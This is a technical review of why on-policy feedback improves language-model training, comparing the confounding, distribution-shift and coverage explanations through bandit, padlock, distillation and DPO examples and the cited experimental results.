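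Counterfactual teaching is fully on-policy feedback, since the model produces the history and someone then judges what should come next. The judge must also know something the model does not. The method would be demanding for chatbots, where the same word can come from the user, as an observation, or from the model, as an action. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating these as two different symbols. For a three-word history with two possible words at each position, the model would then have 64 histories to learn instead of 8.

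### Why more demonstrations do not help

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert present and can't be run on stored records alone. Suppose the expert in a record pulled arm 2 first. The model predicts the first pull and receives its penalty, then samples its own pull and gets arm 3. The record can't be used past this point, because it doesn't include the reward arm 3 would have given or what the expert would have advised next.

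Switching to a record that begins with arm 3 doesn't solve the problem. The expert pulls arm 3 first mainly when it is the best arm, so arm 3 is best in 60% of those records. When the model pulls arm 3 first, arm 3 is best only 20% of the time. Adding a million more expert records would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 20%.

Confounding is a different problem from sparse data. When a model errs because its training data included few or no examples of a situation, more data or a better network can help. Confounding persists even if the dataset contains every possible sequence many times over and the model predicts them all as well as possible. Ortega and colleagues draw this contrast with DAgger, which also queries an expert about situations the learner has reached, but was designed to reduce errors in unfamiliar situations.

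Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues tested the claim on the same five-armed bandit in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022). They generated new expert records for every training update, so their network never ran short of data. The network learned almost exactly the policy that conditioning gives, and it performed much worse than the expert when it chose its own actions.

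The same thing happened in three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped. Only the expert had information about the swap. Asking the expert about situations the imitator had reached brought the imitator's performance close to that of one given the hidden variable from the start.

Vuorio and colleagues also prove that offline data can be enough to learn the intervention policy under strong assumptions. The hidden variable must stay fixed within each record, and each record must be infinitely long and repeat every action in every situation infinitely often. The learner can then tell from the payouts alone which arm was best in each record, and use this to calculate the policy. It must also model the hidden cause explicitly, which ordinary imitation does not do. Few documents come close to meeting these conditions.

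Demonstrations can also work when the experts have no private knowledge. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate experts who began each episode by changing five variables in turn and watching the effects, then used what they had found to raise one chosen variable. Variable D never affected variable E in the training records but did in the test, and the agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. The records contained everything the experts relied on, so the agent had nothing hidden to infer from its own actions. Lampinen and colleagues still describe passive learning as inherently limited, and their agent needed to be able to experiment during the test.

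### Real outcomes in place of an expert

Experts who know the hidden variable and can comment on every step are rare. Douglas and colleagues show that real outcomes can also correct the model's predictions. In their example, a trader uses information that the records omit to buy before share prices rise and sell before they fall. Every trade in the records makes a profit, so a model trained on them predicts a profit after any trade. If rises and falls are equally common, half of the model's own trades will lose money.

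The remedy is to let the model trade, record the results and retrain it on them. The model learns P(profit | a) from the expert's records, because the expert's trades depend on the hidden state of the market. The model's own trades are unrelated to that state, so it learns P(profit | do(a)) from their results. Acting without the expert's information has the same effect as assigning treatments at random in a clinical trial. Nobody has to reveal the hidden state, but it has to vary independently of the model's choices, and someone has to record the true outcome. The retrained model correctly predicts that its trades will make a profit half the time, though it still cannot predict which way the market will move.

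The correction depends on real outcomes. If the model writes both its trades and their results, every trade will end in profit, and retraining on this text will teach the model that its predictions were right. Ortega and colleagues warn that the same would happen if developers retrained a model on web text that included its own output.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) describes the underlying difference between human and generated text. A word in a human text has to fit a continuation that does not adapt to it, whereas a model writes the continuation to fit what it has already written. In one experiment, a model wrote 32 tokens in the middle of a human text, and then the original text resumed. The fluent generated passage disrupted prediction of the first human token after it more than random tokens did. One would expect this if plausible text misleads a predictor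 about what comes next and gibberish does not, although the experiment did not test for confounding.

Training on fresh text from the model itself is therefore not enough unless the feedback also depends on the hidden fact. A reward model that scores a confident false claim about Maxwell as highly as a true one would leave the error in place, however many new samples it scored.

Researchers disagree about whether standard alignment training meets this condition. Douglas and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce self-delusion. Esanu, in *Scrutinizing the foundations*, argues that such training reduces exposure bias, another name for the distribution-shift problem, but does not explicitly address confounding. Both could be right, because the training objective does not separate actions from observations, but a judge who checks the facts can still supply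 the missing outcomes.

### A hidden player

Douglas and colleagues identify a related problem in which the hidden variable is the player's skill. Developers can turn a predictor into an agent by labelling each training record with its result, then asking the model to continue a record labelled as a success. The model then chooses the moves that successful players in the data tended to make, which may be poor choices for an agent that will play well from then on.

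Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever comes later, and every other sequence loses. So a diamond is the best first choice if the player follows it with two more.

Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to choose two more, while half of those who start with a heart win. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is

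(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

A model asked for a win will therefore start with a diamond only a third of the time. If it does, it will always choose two more diamonds and win, because every winner in the data who started with a diamond did the same. Its first move reflects other players' later mistakes, which it would not make itself. The model chooses its current action as if a less competent player would choose the later ones, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence.

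Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. The model wins every game it starts with a diamond and half of those it starts with a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond.

| Player | Probability of starting with a diamond | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the data | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked for a win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
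| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind leads to an optimal policy. The proof covers games with a finite number of states, actions and steps, where the reward comes at the end and the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability. It also assumes that the model learns each new set of successes perfectly.

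The case for on-policy data is weaker here than with self-delusion, because the records of the three-card game leave out nothing about the game itself. More data of the same kind would not help a model that only imitates winners, but an offline planner could use the random players' results to work backwards from the last card and find that three diamonds always win. Retraining a model on its own successes is also a simple form of reinforcement learning, so its benefit here does not distinguish the confounding view from other explanations of why rewarded practice helps.

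### A padlock and noughts and crosses

Douglas and colleagues tested both problems on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For self-delusion, they used a simulated padlock that opened when all 15 of its switches were in the right position. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the last five changed at random. The experts in the training data always knew the whole code and needed at most 15 flips. A model could learn the first ten positions from their games but could not know the last five.

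A simpler version with three unknown switches shows how the delusion arises. Flipping the switches one after another tries four of the eight combinations. An expert would have opened the lock by then, so the model predicts with almost complete confidence that it is open. But when the model itself plays, the right combination may well be among the four it hasn't tried.

Douglas and colleagues measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock was open and the correct probability. After training on the experts' games, the model scored 1.386, the same as a model that gives success a probability of 1 when the true chance is one in four. Douglas and colleagues then had the model play, marked its failed games as failures and trained it on the results. Its score dropped to 0.177, but the share of padlocks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

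The small gain in success is understandable, because the feedback showed the model that its guesses often failed but didn't reveal the next code. The model could still have learned to keep trying new combinations. Flipping each of the five unknown switches once tries six of the 32 combinations, which would open about 19% of padlocks. The model's success rate stayed just below that, so it probably learned to doubt its guesses without learning to search much further. The experts' games still helped, since a model trained only on random play opened 0.05% of padlocks.

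To study predictor-policy incoherence, Douglas and colleagues trained a model with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They had it play to win against an opponent that moved at random, then trained it on its own games in two rounds. A win scored 1 point and a draw scored half a point. When the model moved first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first round and 0.83 after the second. When it moved second, its average score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first round and stayed there after the second.

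The measure of incoherence, which compares the model's moves when asked to win with its moves when predicting a game, did not follow the same pattern. When the model moved first, incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This does not contradict the theory of Douglas and colleagues, who had predicted better play at each stage but greater coherence only in the long run. But incoherence did not fall steadily as play improved, so the experiment cannot show that the model played better because it had become more coherent. They also report no comparison with a model given the same amount of extra training on other games.

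The padlock results raise a further doubt about how much on-policy feedback can achieve by removing confounding. Better calibrated predictions can stop a model from building on a bad guess, but the improvements in the earlier comparisons of online and offline training were mostly in response quality. *PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher can fail to improve a student if the teacher relies on information the student lacks. In its example, a response is a string of zeros and ones, and it succeeds if all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit at random. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's finished response and recommends that digit at every position. A student that followed this advice would always succeed. But the student can't predict the last digit before it appears, so the recommendation seems equally likely to be zero or one, and training changes nothing.

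A similar problem limits on-policy self-distillation, a recent method for training language models to reason. The student writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and a copy of the model that has also seen a reference solution supplies probabilities for each next token. This resembles counterfactual teaching, with the better-informed copy as the expert. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove that the student can at best match the teacher's average over the reference solutions that are possible given what the student sees.

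In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the method's benefit shrank from 3.05 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.14 points for one with 8 billion. About 70% of the training attempts at the two smaller sizes never reached a correct answer, and on those the teacher relied heavily on the reference solution. They then trained mainly on attempts that had reached the correct answer, which required eight attempts per problem and raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at every size. A reference solution differs from the trader's inside information, though, because a good enough student could work it out from the problem. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a teacher's extra information is safe when the student can reconstruct it from what it sees, and harmful when the student has to assume it.

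### When the effect fades

Self-delusion depends on how much the model's context leaves out. If each box were labeled with its contents, the model could read the label before choosing, and its choice would add no evidence. Conditioning and intervening would then give the same prediction. Likewise, a model that has the paper's title page in its prompt has no reason to infer the author from a name it has just written. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many domains where observations are this informative.

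The effect can also be small when the context reveals the hidden variable only gradually. In the bandit, a pull shifted the odds by a factor of 6 and a payout by a factor of 3, so the false evidence from a pull outweighed the true evidence from a payout. Vuorio and colleagues varied the expert's consistency and the reliability of the payouts. Conditioning worked about as well as the expert when the expert's choices were more random than the payouts, but it failed when the expert was consistent and the payouts were noisy.

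These conditions make the confounding view testable. If it is right, on-policy feedback should help language models most when the people who wrote the training text relied on facts that are missing from the prompt and that later text does little to reveal. When the prompt contains everything the writers knew, the benefit due to confounding should disappear, and any remaining advantage must have another cause.

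## The distribution-shift view: errors on text the model wrote itself

On-policy feedback could help even if the training text included everything its writers knew. On the distribution-shift view, this is because the model trains on other people's text, where the prefix (the text so far) is usually competent. When the model writes for itself, the prefix contains its own mistakes, and one mistake can lead to more.

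### How small errors compound

The mathematics comes from research on imitation, where training on an expert's demonstrations goes by the name of behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a task of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the situations that the expert gets into, the learner's action differs from the expert's with an average probability of ε. If J is the expected total cost, then

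J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The learner has T chances to leave the expert's path, so it leaves with probability at most Tε. Once off the path, it may do badly at every remaining step, which is why the bound has a second factor of T.

Suppose a prompt contains the word "yes" or "no" and the answer must repeat that word 100 times. The learner has picked up the rule "copy the previous word", but it writes the opposite word with probability ε. On the expert's text the previous word is always right, so the learner makes Tε mistakes on average. On its own text, a slip makes every later word wrong until a second slip happens to undo it. The expected number of mistakes is then

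(T + 1)/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

Ross and colleagues cite this formula from earlier work on predicting sequences. It gives the following results:

| Length and slip rate | Mistakes on the expert's text | Mistakes on its own text | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 steps, 0.1% | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 100 steps, 1% | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

When slips are rare, doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. A developer who tested this learner only on the expert's text would see a 1% error rate and have no warning of the 28.7 mistakes.

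Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and repeats the cycle. A learner with an error rate of ε in the situations that it reaches itself satisfies

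J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the yes-or-no task, the expert would look back at the prompt and write the right word next, so u is 1. A learner that had practised this until its error rate on its own text was 1% would make about one mistake in 100 words instead of 28.7. If a single wrong step can ruin everything after it, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for behaviour cloning.

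DAgger needs an expert who can label any situation and roughly uT rounds of data collection to come within a constant of this bound. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural network training generally does not satisfy. The two error rates may also differ, because continuing a flawed text can be harder than continuing a good one.

### When cloning escapes the quadratic bound

The T²ε bound treats the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how many demonstrations a learner needs, and they reach a more favourable answer for offline training. They study the logarithmic loss, the one that language models already use. Their main result assumes that some setting of the learner's network would reproduce the expert exactly, and that the same network handles every step, as a transformer does. For an expert who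 always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the largest possible total reward. Length matters only through R, so the shortfall grows in proportion to length if each step can earn a point, but need not grow if only the final answer earns points.

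The proof uses the chance that the learner and expert disagree anywhere in an answer. Until their first disagreement they have written the same text, so this chance is the same whether the expert or the learner is writing, and errors don't multiply. This is easy to miss when error is measured per step. An independent error rate of 1% per step gives a 63% chance of at least one disagreement in 100 steps, but enough full demonstrations can reduce the chance of any disagreement in the whole answer to 1%.

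Under these assumptions, no online method improves on cloning for every class of policies. Quadratic growth can return when experts vary their choices, as human writers do, but Foster and colleagues prove that online imitation can't avoid it in general either. Compounding error alone therefore can't justify on-policy training.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the network can match the expert, though. A small model usually can't reproduce a large one, and the error that remains can again grow with length. Foster and colleagues also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very complicated. An offline learner needs many demonstrations to imitate that move, while an online learner can give up on it and learn to recover at the second.

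In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with task length for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. It did grow when transformers had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer bracket sequences requiring a more complex expert, and their measure of the expert network's complexity rose with length.

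### An exact learner and a brake light

A learner that matches the expert perfectly after every prefix has no distribution shift. If a model gave each next token exactly the probability that human writers give it, its own texts would have the same distribution as theirs, and it would never have to continue an unfamiliar prefix. Confounding would remain, as it did for the exact model in Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog. The exact model's papers would look just like human papers, so they would discuss authors with the same confidence even though the model had guessed the authors' names.

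Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, work out this bias for a case where even the expert misses part of the picture. Airline staff set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events that the records omit, while fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the staff at the time, also move the final ticket price. A cloner with unlimited data learns

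E[price | history] = E[expert's choice | history] + E[cost noise | history]

The last term is not zero, because past prices partly reflect the same costs. Shao and colleagues can remove it offline by using history old enough that its noise is unrelated to today's. They have to assume that the noise is added to the action and that its influence ends after a known number of steps. Their method can't recover seasonal knowledge that can't be inferred from the history.

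A third problem, causal confusion, resembles both of the others. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a learner that imitates a driver from camera images that include a brake light on the dashboard. When the driver brakes for a pedestrian, the light comes on. Because braking usually lasts for several frames, "brake if the light is on" predicts the driver's next action very well. But when the learner drives by this rule, the light stays off until the learner brakes, so it may not brake for pedestrians at all.

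The learner can see everything relevant, including the pedestrian, but it has credited the light instead. This resembles distribution shift because the learner fails in situations that its own driving creates, and an exact learner would be safe, since the records include moments when a pedestrian appears and the light is still off. It also resembles confounding, because the learner treats the light as a cause of braking when the pedestrian explains both the light and the continued braking. The copying rule in the yes-or-no task is the same sort of mistake. It works on the expert's text only because the expert's previous word was right.

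An expert who comments on the learner's own attempts can help with all three problems, so if the learner improves after such training, we cannot tell which problem the comments helped fix. An experiment would be more informative if the expert could read only what the learner can also read.

### Distillation on the student's own text

Distillation comes close to that experiment. It trains a small language model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Developers traditionally did this on fixed text from people or from the teacher. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) applied DAgger's idea to distillation in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*. The student writes an answer, and then trains to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token after the student's own prefix. The teacher sees only the same prompt and prefix as the student.

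The students were T5 models with 77 million to 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. All had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over the students, on-policy distillation improved on the starting model 2.1 times as much as the usual methods did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. On summarization and arithmetic, one of the usual methods applied the same loss to fixed text, so the comparison isolates the effect of who wrote the text fairly well. The benefit was smaller in general instruction tuning, at 2 points on one broad benchmark and 1 point on another.

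This is good evidence that on-policy feedback can help even without hidden facts in the prompt. It doesn't rule out confounding entirely, because the teacher's larger network stores more knowledge, and a fact the student has no room to store has much the same effect as one the records omit. In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher also receives the reference answer, so it is explicitly given information that is hidden from the student.

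### Own text helps more than fresh text

On-policy distillation has since become a common stage in training reasoning models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested which part of it matters. They compared standard on-policy distillation, which samples new answers from the student as it changes, with a version that uses a fixed set of answers each student generated before training. Everything else was the same, and the teacher again received only the prompt and the student's prefix.

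The frozen text gave better results on competition mathematics than fresh text in 14 of 17 student-teacher pairs, with models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. In the other three pairs, it trailed by at most 2.6 points. One student with 14 billion parameters finished 13.1 points higher with frozen text. Another, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved from 9.0% to 39.8% while learning only from answers it had written when it was still scoring 9.0%.

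Text from the teacher did worse than the student's frozen text on both pairs where Zhao and colleagues compared them. It therefore mattered that the student had written the text, but the text did not have to be regenerated as the student changed. This supports a weaker form of the distribution-shift view than the usual one, which would favour the freshest samples.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the harm from fresh text to a second distribution shift, which affects the teacher. As training proceeds, the student's answers tend to grow longer and include text that the teacher would rarely write, so the teacher's probabilities become a poor guide. Raising the length limit on training answers hurt a pair whose models differed a lot but helped a more similar pair. The advantage of frozen text also tended to be larger when teacher and student initially shared fewer of their 64 most likely next tokens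 (a correlation of −0.73). In one of the most similar pairs, the student improved from 67.1% to 74.1% with either fresh or frozen text.

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the teacher's guidance becomes unreliable on prefixes the student wrote. A modified loss raised performance by 19.8% over the standard method. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher failed to improve the student. A teacher's success was predictable from whether its token-by-token scores distinguished the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Unlike a DAgger expert, which is right by definition wherever the learner ends up, a language model acting as the teacher can be wrong.

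Researchers agree less about what to do. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends some initial training on the teacher's text to rescue runs that would otherwise fail. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, this initial training brought the two models slightly closer together but lowered the final accuracy of training on frozen text. Training on frozen text also did worse than training on fresh text when the student was a base model whose first answers were too poor to learn much from.

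### Correcting the shift without sampling

If unfamiliar prefixes are the problem, a developer might keep the teacher's text and give more weight to the parts that the student could plausibly have written. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, multiply the training signal for each token by

weight = p_student / (p_student + p_teacher)

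where p is the probability that each model gives the token after the same prefix. When both models give it 60%, the weight is 0.5. When the teacher gives it 60% and the student 1%, the weight is about 0.016, and the student learns almost nothing from it. An exact correction would use the ratio for the whole text, but over a long answer that ratio can become enormous and make training unstable.

Zhang and colleagues gave the teacher an instruction to plan, solve and verify, which the student did not get, and they kept only solutions with the correct final answer. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, plain fine-tuning on this text scored 58.0% on the MATH500 test, the weighted version 62.6% and Agarwal and colleagues' on-policy method 62.8%. The weighting closed nearly the whole gap between plain fine-tuning and the on-policy method on that test and about half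 of it on Omni-Math, a harder set, but slightly lowered the score on grade-school problems. The untrained student scored 60.2% on MATH500 when given the teacher's instruction, so the gain from training was modest.

Every prefix in this method comes from the teacher, so the student is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. It still did almost as well on MATH500 as a student that had that training. Some of the damage from training on other authors' text may therefore come from pushing the student towards tokens it is not ready to produce, and less of it from compounding errors.

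### Recovering without deleting

Swamy and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the usual case for on-policy training, which is that a learner sees its mistakes and learns to recover from them. They doubt that learning to recover helps a language model unless it can somehow backtrack, because the model can only add tokens and a wrong one stays in the text.

The yes-or-no task shows why the objection goes too far. Its learner can't delete anything either, and the first wrong word counts against it permanently, but recovery still prevents most of the later mistakes. The key quantity in the DAgger bound is u, the loss added by one wrong step when someone competent writes the rest, and it depends on what the judge reads. If a checker looks only at the final answer to a mathematics problem, a later line can retract an error with almost no added loss. If a reader judges a whole summary, a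 false sentence counts against the model permanently, although the model can still avoid building on it.

Models can learn to make such retractions, but the source of the mistakes matters. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had models attempt a problem and then try again without telling them whether the first attempt was right. When they fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of corrections, its ability to correct mistakes suffered from distribution shift. It got better at correcting the first attempts in that set but worse at correcting its own new ones.

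They then used reinforcement learning on the model's own pairs of attempts. The feedback came from a checker with the correct answers, which the model did not see, rather than from a teacher. Before this training, a second attempt at the MATH problems lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash by 11.2 points. Afterwards, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The result shows that a model can learn on-policy to recover from its errors. It does not show that distribution shift was the only obstacle, because the checker also supplied information about correctness that the model lacked.

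Reasoning models revise their steps within a single answer, which gives them a practical substitute for deletion. But Zhao and colleagues cite several reports of on-policy distillation producing students that keep correcting themselves until they run out of space, without giving a final answer. In their own experiments, the performance of Qwen3 students in reasoning mode collapsed during on-policy training but kept improving with training on frozen text.

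The objection therefore fails in principle for long mathematical answers, where a model can benefit from practice on its own errors. It is stronger for the tasks on which researchers first measured the gap between online and offline preference training. Swamy and colleagues' experiments used short summaries, which leave few steps for errors to compound and little room to correct them.

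## The coverage view: offline losses do not control what the data leave out

The coverage view doesn't depend on response length, so it can explain a gap even on short summaries. It treats a whole response as a single choice and focuses on responses missing from the dataset, which a DPO update does not directly control.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fit its data almost perfectly and still produce an arbitrarily bad policy. An online learner with the same data avoids this if its reward model's scores are bounded.

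### Two coverage conditions

Suppose that all the responses in the dataset come from the reference model. The dataset covers a policy well if the policy writes no response much more often than the reference model does. Global coverage sets a limit on this ratio for every prompt x, every response y and every possible policy π:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo

One possible policy always writes the reference model's least likely response, so C_glo must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁴⁹ possible texts of 53 tokens, the maximum summary length in Song and colleagues' experiments. At least one of them has a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁹ or less, so C_glo is at least 10²⁴⁹. Global coverage can therefore hold for a language model, but only with a constant too large to be useful.

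A weaker condition limits the ratio only for policies close to the reference model:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_KL whenever KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε_KL

C_KL is never larger than C_glo, but it can still be large. A policy with a KL divergence below 1 from the reference model can assign 10% probability to a response that the reference model produces once in 220,000 samples.

Coverage matters because the dataset shows only how accurate the learned rewards are on the reference model's responses. If the average error there is 0.01, and a policy writes some of those responses 100 times as often, its own average error can reach 1. Let J be the KL-regularized objective, computed with the true reward. Song and colleagues prove two bounds:

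J(π_opt) − J(π_DPO) ≤ constant × C_glo × √ε_DPO

J(π_opt) − J(π_online) ≤ constant × C_KL × √ε_RM

Here ε_DPO is the mean squared error of DPO's implicit reward on the reference model's responses, and ε_RM is the same error for a separate reward model. The bounds differ only in the coverage they require. They are worst-case limits, so we can't tell from them how large the gap will be in practice. The second bound assumes the online learner finds the exact maximum of its objective, which PPO only approximates.

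### A response that is missing from the data

DPO's bound could be loose, so Song and colleagues give a counterexample to show that DPO does need global coverage. There are three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. Take β = 0.1, and suppose the best policy writes A 80% of the time and B 20%. DPO learns rewards that are 0.01 too low for both A and B, a mean squared error of only 0.0001. A policy's probabilities depend on the reward divided by β, so this error multiplies the probabilities of A and B by exp(−0.01/0.1), or about 0.905.

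| Response | Reference model | Best policy | Policy that DPO may produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 72.4% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 18.1% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |

A is still four times as likely as B. The DPO loss depends only on that ratio, so it is the same for both policies. The remaining 9.5% of the probability goes to C, which the reference model never generates, so the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

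The loss would also be the same if A and B each kept only a tenth of their probability and the rest went to C. Song and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that DPO gets the rewards themselves nearly right, although its training fits only the differences between them. DPO fails even under this assumption. IPO has the same problem even when the policy exactly minimises the expected IPO loss.

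The infinite loss is somewhat artificial, because language models give every response at least a tiny probability. If the reference model wrote C in one of every million responses, the KL divergence would be about 1.2, compared with 0.19 for the best policy. But the trained policy would still write C in nearly one of every ten responses, and the data would not show whether C was harmless or terrible.

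Online training avoids the problem only if the reward model's scores are bounded. If the reward model could give C an unlimited score, the online policy would end up writing only C. Song and colleagues assume that every score lies between −R′ and R′, so the KL divergence is at most 2R′/β. They consider this assumption realistic because developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is unbounded and can become very large where π_ref is tiny.

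Even with bounded scores, the guarantee is too loose for developers to rely on. If R′ is 1 and β is 0.05, the KL divergence can be as high as 40. The online policy could then write a response up to 2 × 10¹⁷ times as often as the reference model does, though this limit is far tighter than 10²⁴⁹.

The bound on scores also explains why Song and colleagues' result appears to conflict with that of Swamy and colleagues, who prove that online and offline training have the same best policies regardless of coverage. That proof assumes exact optimization and a reward model that can represent the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward. Song and colleagues' reward model cannot, because its scores are bounded. Their result therefore depends on what the two learners can represent as well as on where the samples come from.

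Coverage also depends on how well the model generalizes. During DPO training, the probabilities of the better and worse responses in a pair often both fall, so some probability must be moving to other text. Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 shared features and labelled pairs from only half of them. Both DPO and an online method lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data but raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In another simulation, the responses shared no features. DPO again moved probability to responses outside the data, but it could favour poor ones over the best one. A fall in the probability of preferred responses therefore does not by itself show that training has failed.

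### HyPO: new samples without new labels

A developer can detect this kind of drift without a judge by sampling from the trained policy. In the example where the reference model writes C once in a million attempts, 20 samples from the trained policy would have an 86% chance of including C. The log of C's probability ratio, log(π/π_ref), would be 11.5, compared with 0.37 for A. The fixed dataset cannot provide this check because it contains only A and B.

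Song and colleagues built a method called HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization) on this idea. Each training step includes an ordinary DPO update on labelled pairs from the fixed dataset. The current policy also generates two new responses to each prompt, and the update lowers the probability of the one with the higher ratio, relative to that of the other. Nobody judges the new responses, which serve only to estimate and reduce the KL divergence.

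They compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using GPT-4 as the judge and three training runs per method:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The evidence is stronger for the larger model. At the smaller size, the 4.3-point difference is less than twice the standard deviation between runs, about 2.5 points for each method. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model when Song and colleagues trained for five passes through the data. But they used the same β for both methods, so DPO with a stronger penalty might have achieved some of the same benefit. HyPO was also slower, taking four to five hours compared with one to two for DPO.

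HyPO's gain is hard to explain by confounding. Its on-policy samples are unjudged, so the model cannot learn the true effects of its own words from them. At least some of the benefit of on-policy text therefore seems to come from controlling drift.

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO on summaries. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit one, a possibility their theory does not cover.

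On general chat, HyPO mainly prevented a decline. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 8.10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Its score fell to 7.75 after DPO but was 8.09 after HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which adjusts for the length of answers, HyPO's win rate was 30.7% and DPO's was 28.4%. HyPO also penalized long answers in these experiments, so the KL control may not account for the whole difference.

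### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as a fixed property of the reference model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* examines how coverage changes when the learner keeps collecting labels for its own responses. The first batch of labels moves the policy closer to the best one. The improved policy writes good responses more often, so the next batch gives more information about them, and the next update can be more accurate.

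Let C measure how poorly the starting model covers the best policy, R how far apart the two may be, and ε the error that the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the numbers of labelled pairs required are:

Offline: C / ε²

On-policy: the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R/ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, the offline learner needs about 100,000 pairs and the on-policy learner about 3,700. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs the offline learner needs for every further gain in precision, but it affects the on-policy learner only early on. The on-policy learner's first batch must still be large enough to contain useful information about good responses. If the starting model almost never writes a good response, sampling from it will be slow to help.

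The proof assumes a simple class of policies that includes the best one, and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. More importantly, it assumes that every round brings new labels from a judge with the right preferences. It therefore explains the advantage of fresh feedback more directly than that of online training with a fixed, imperfect reward model.

Carefully chosen offline data can replace some of this sampling. In a variant of the method, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to make rewards easy to estimate for every response. The number of pairs this variant needs no longer depends on C, and two rounds are enough. But finding the fixed distribution requires a separate calculation for every prompt, which would be difficult for a real language model.

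The accompanying experiments compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five passes through the first round's data. In both arms, the model being trained generated the text and the same reward model judged it. On summaries, the on-policy version improved quickly, while the version that reused data levelled off early and then got worse. But the on-policy version also received five times as many labelled pairs, so fresher data alone may not explain the difference.

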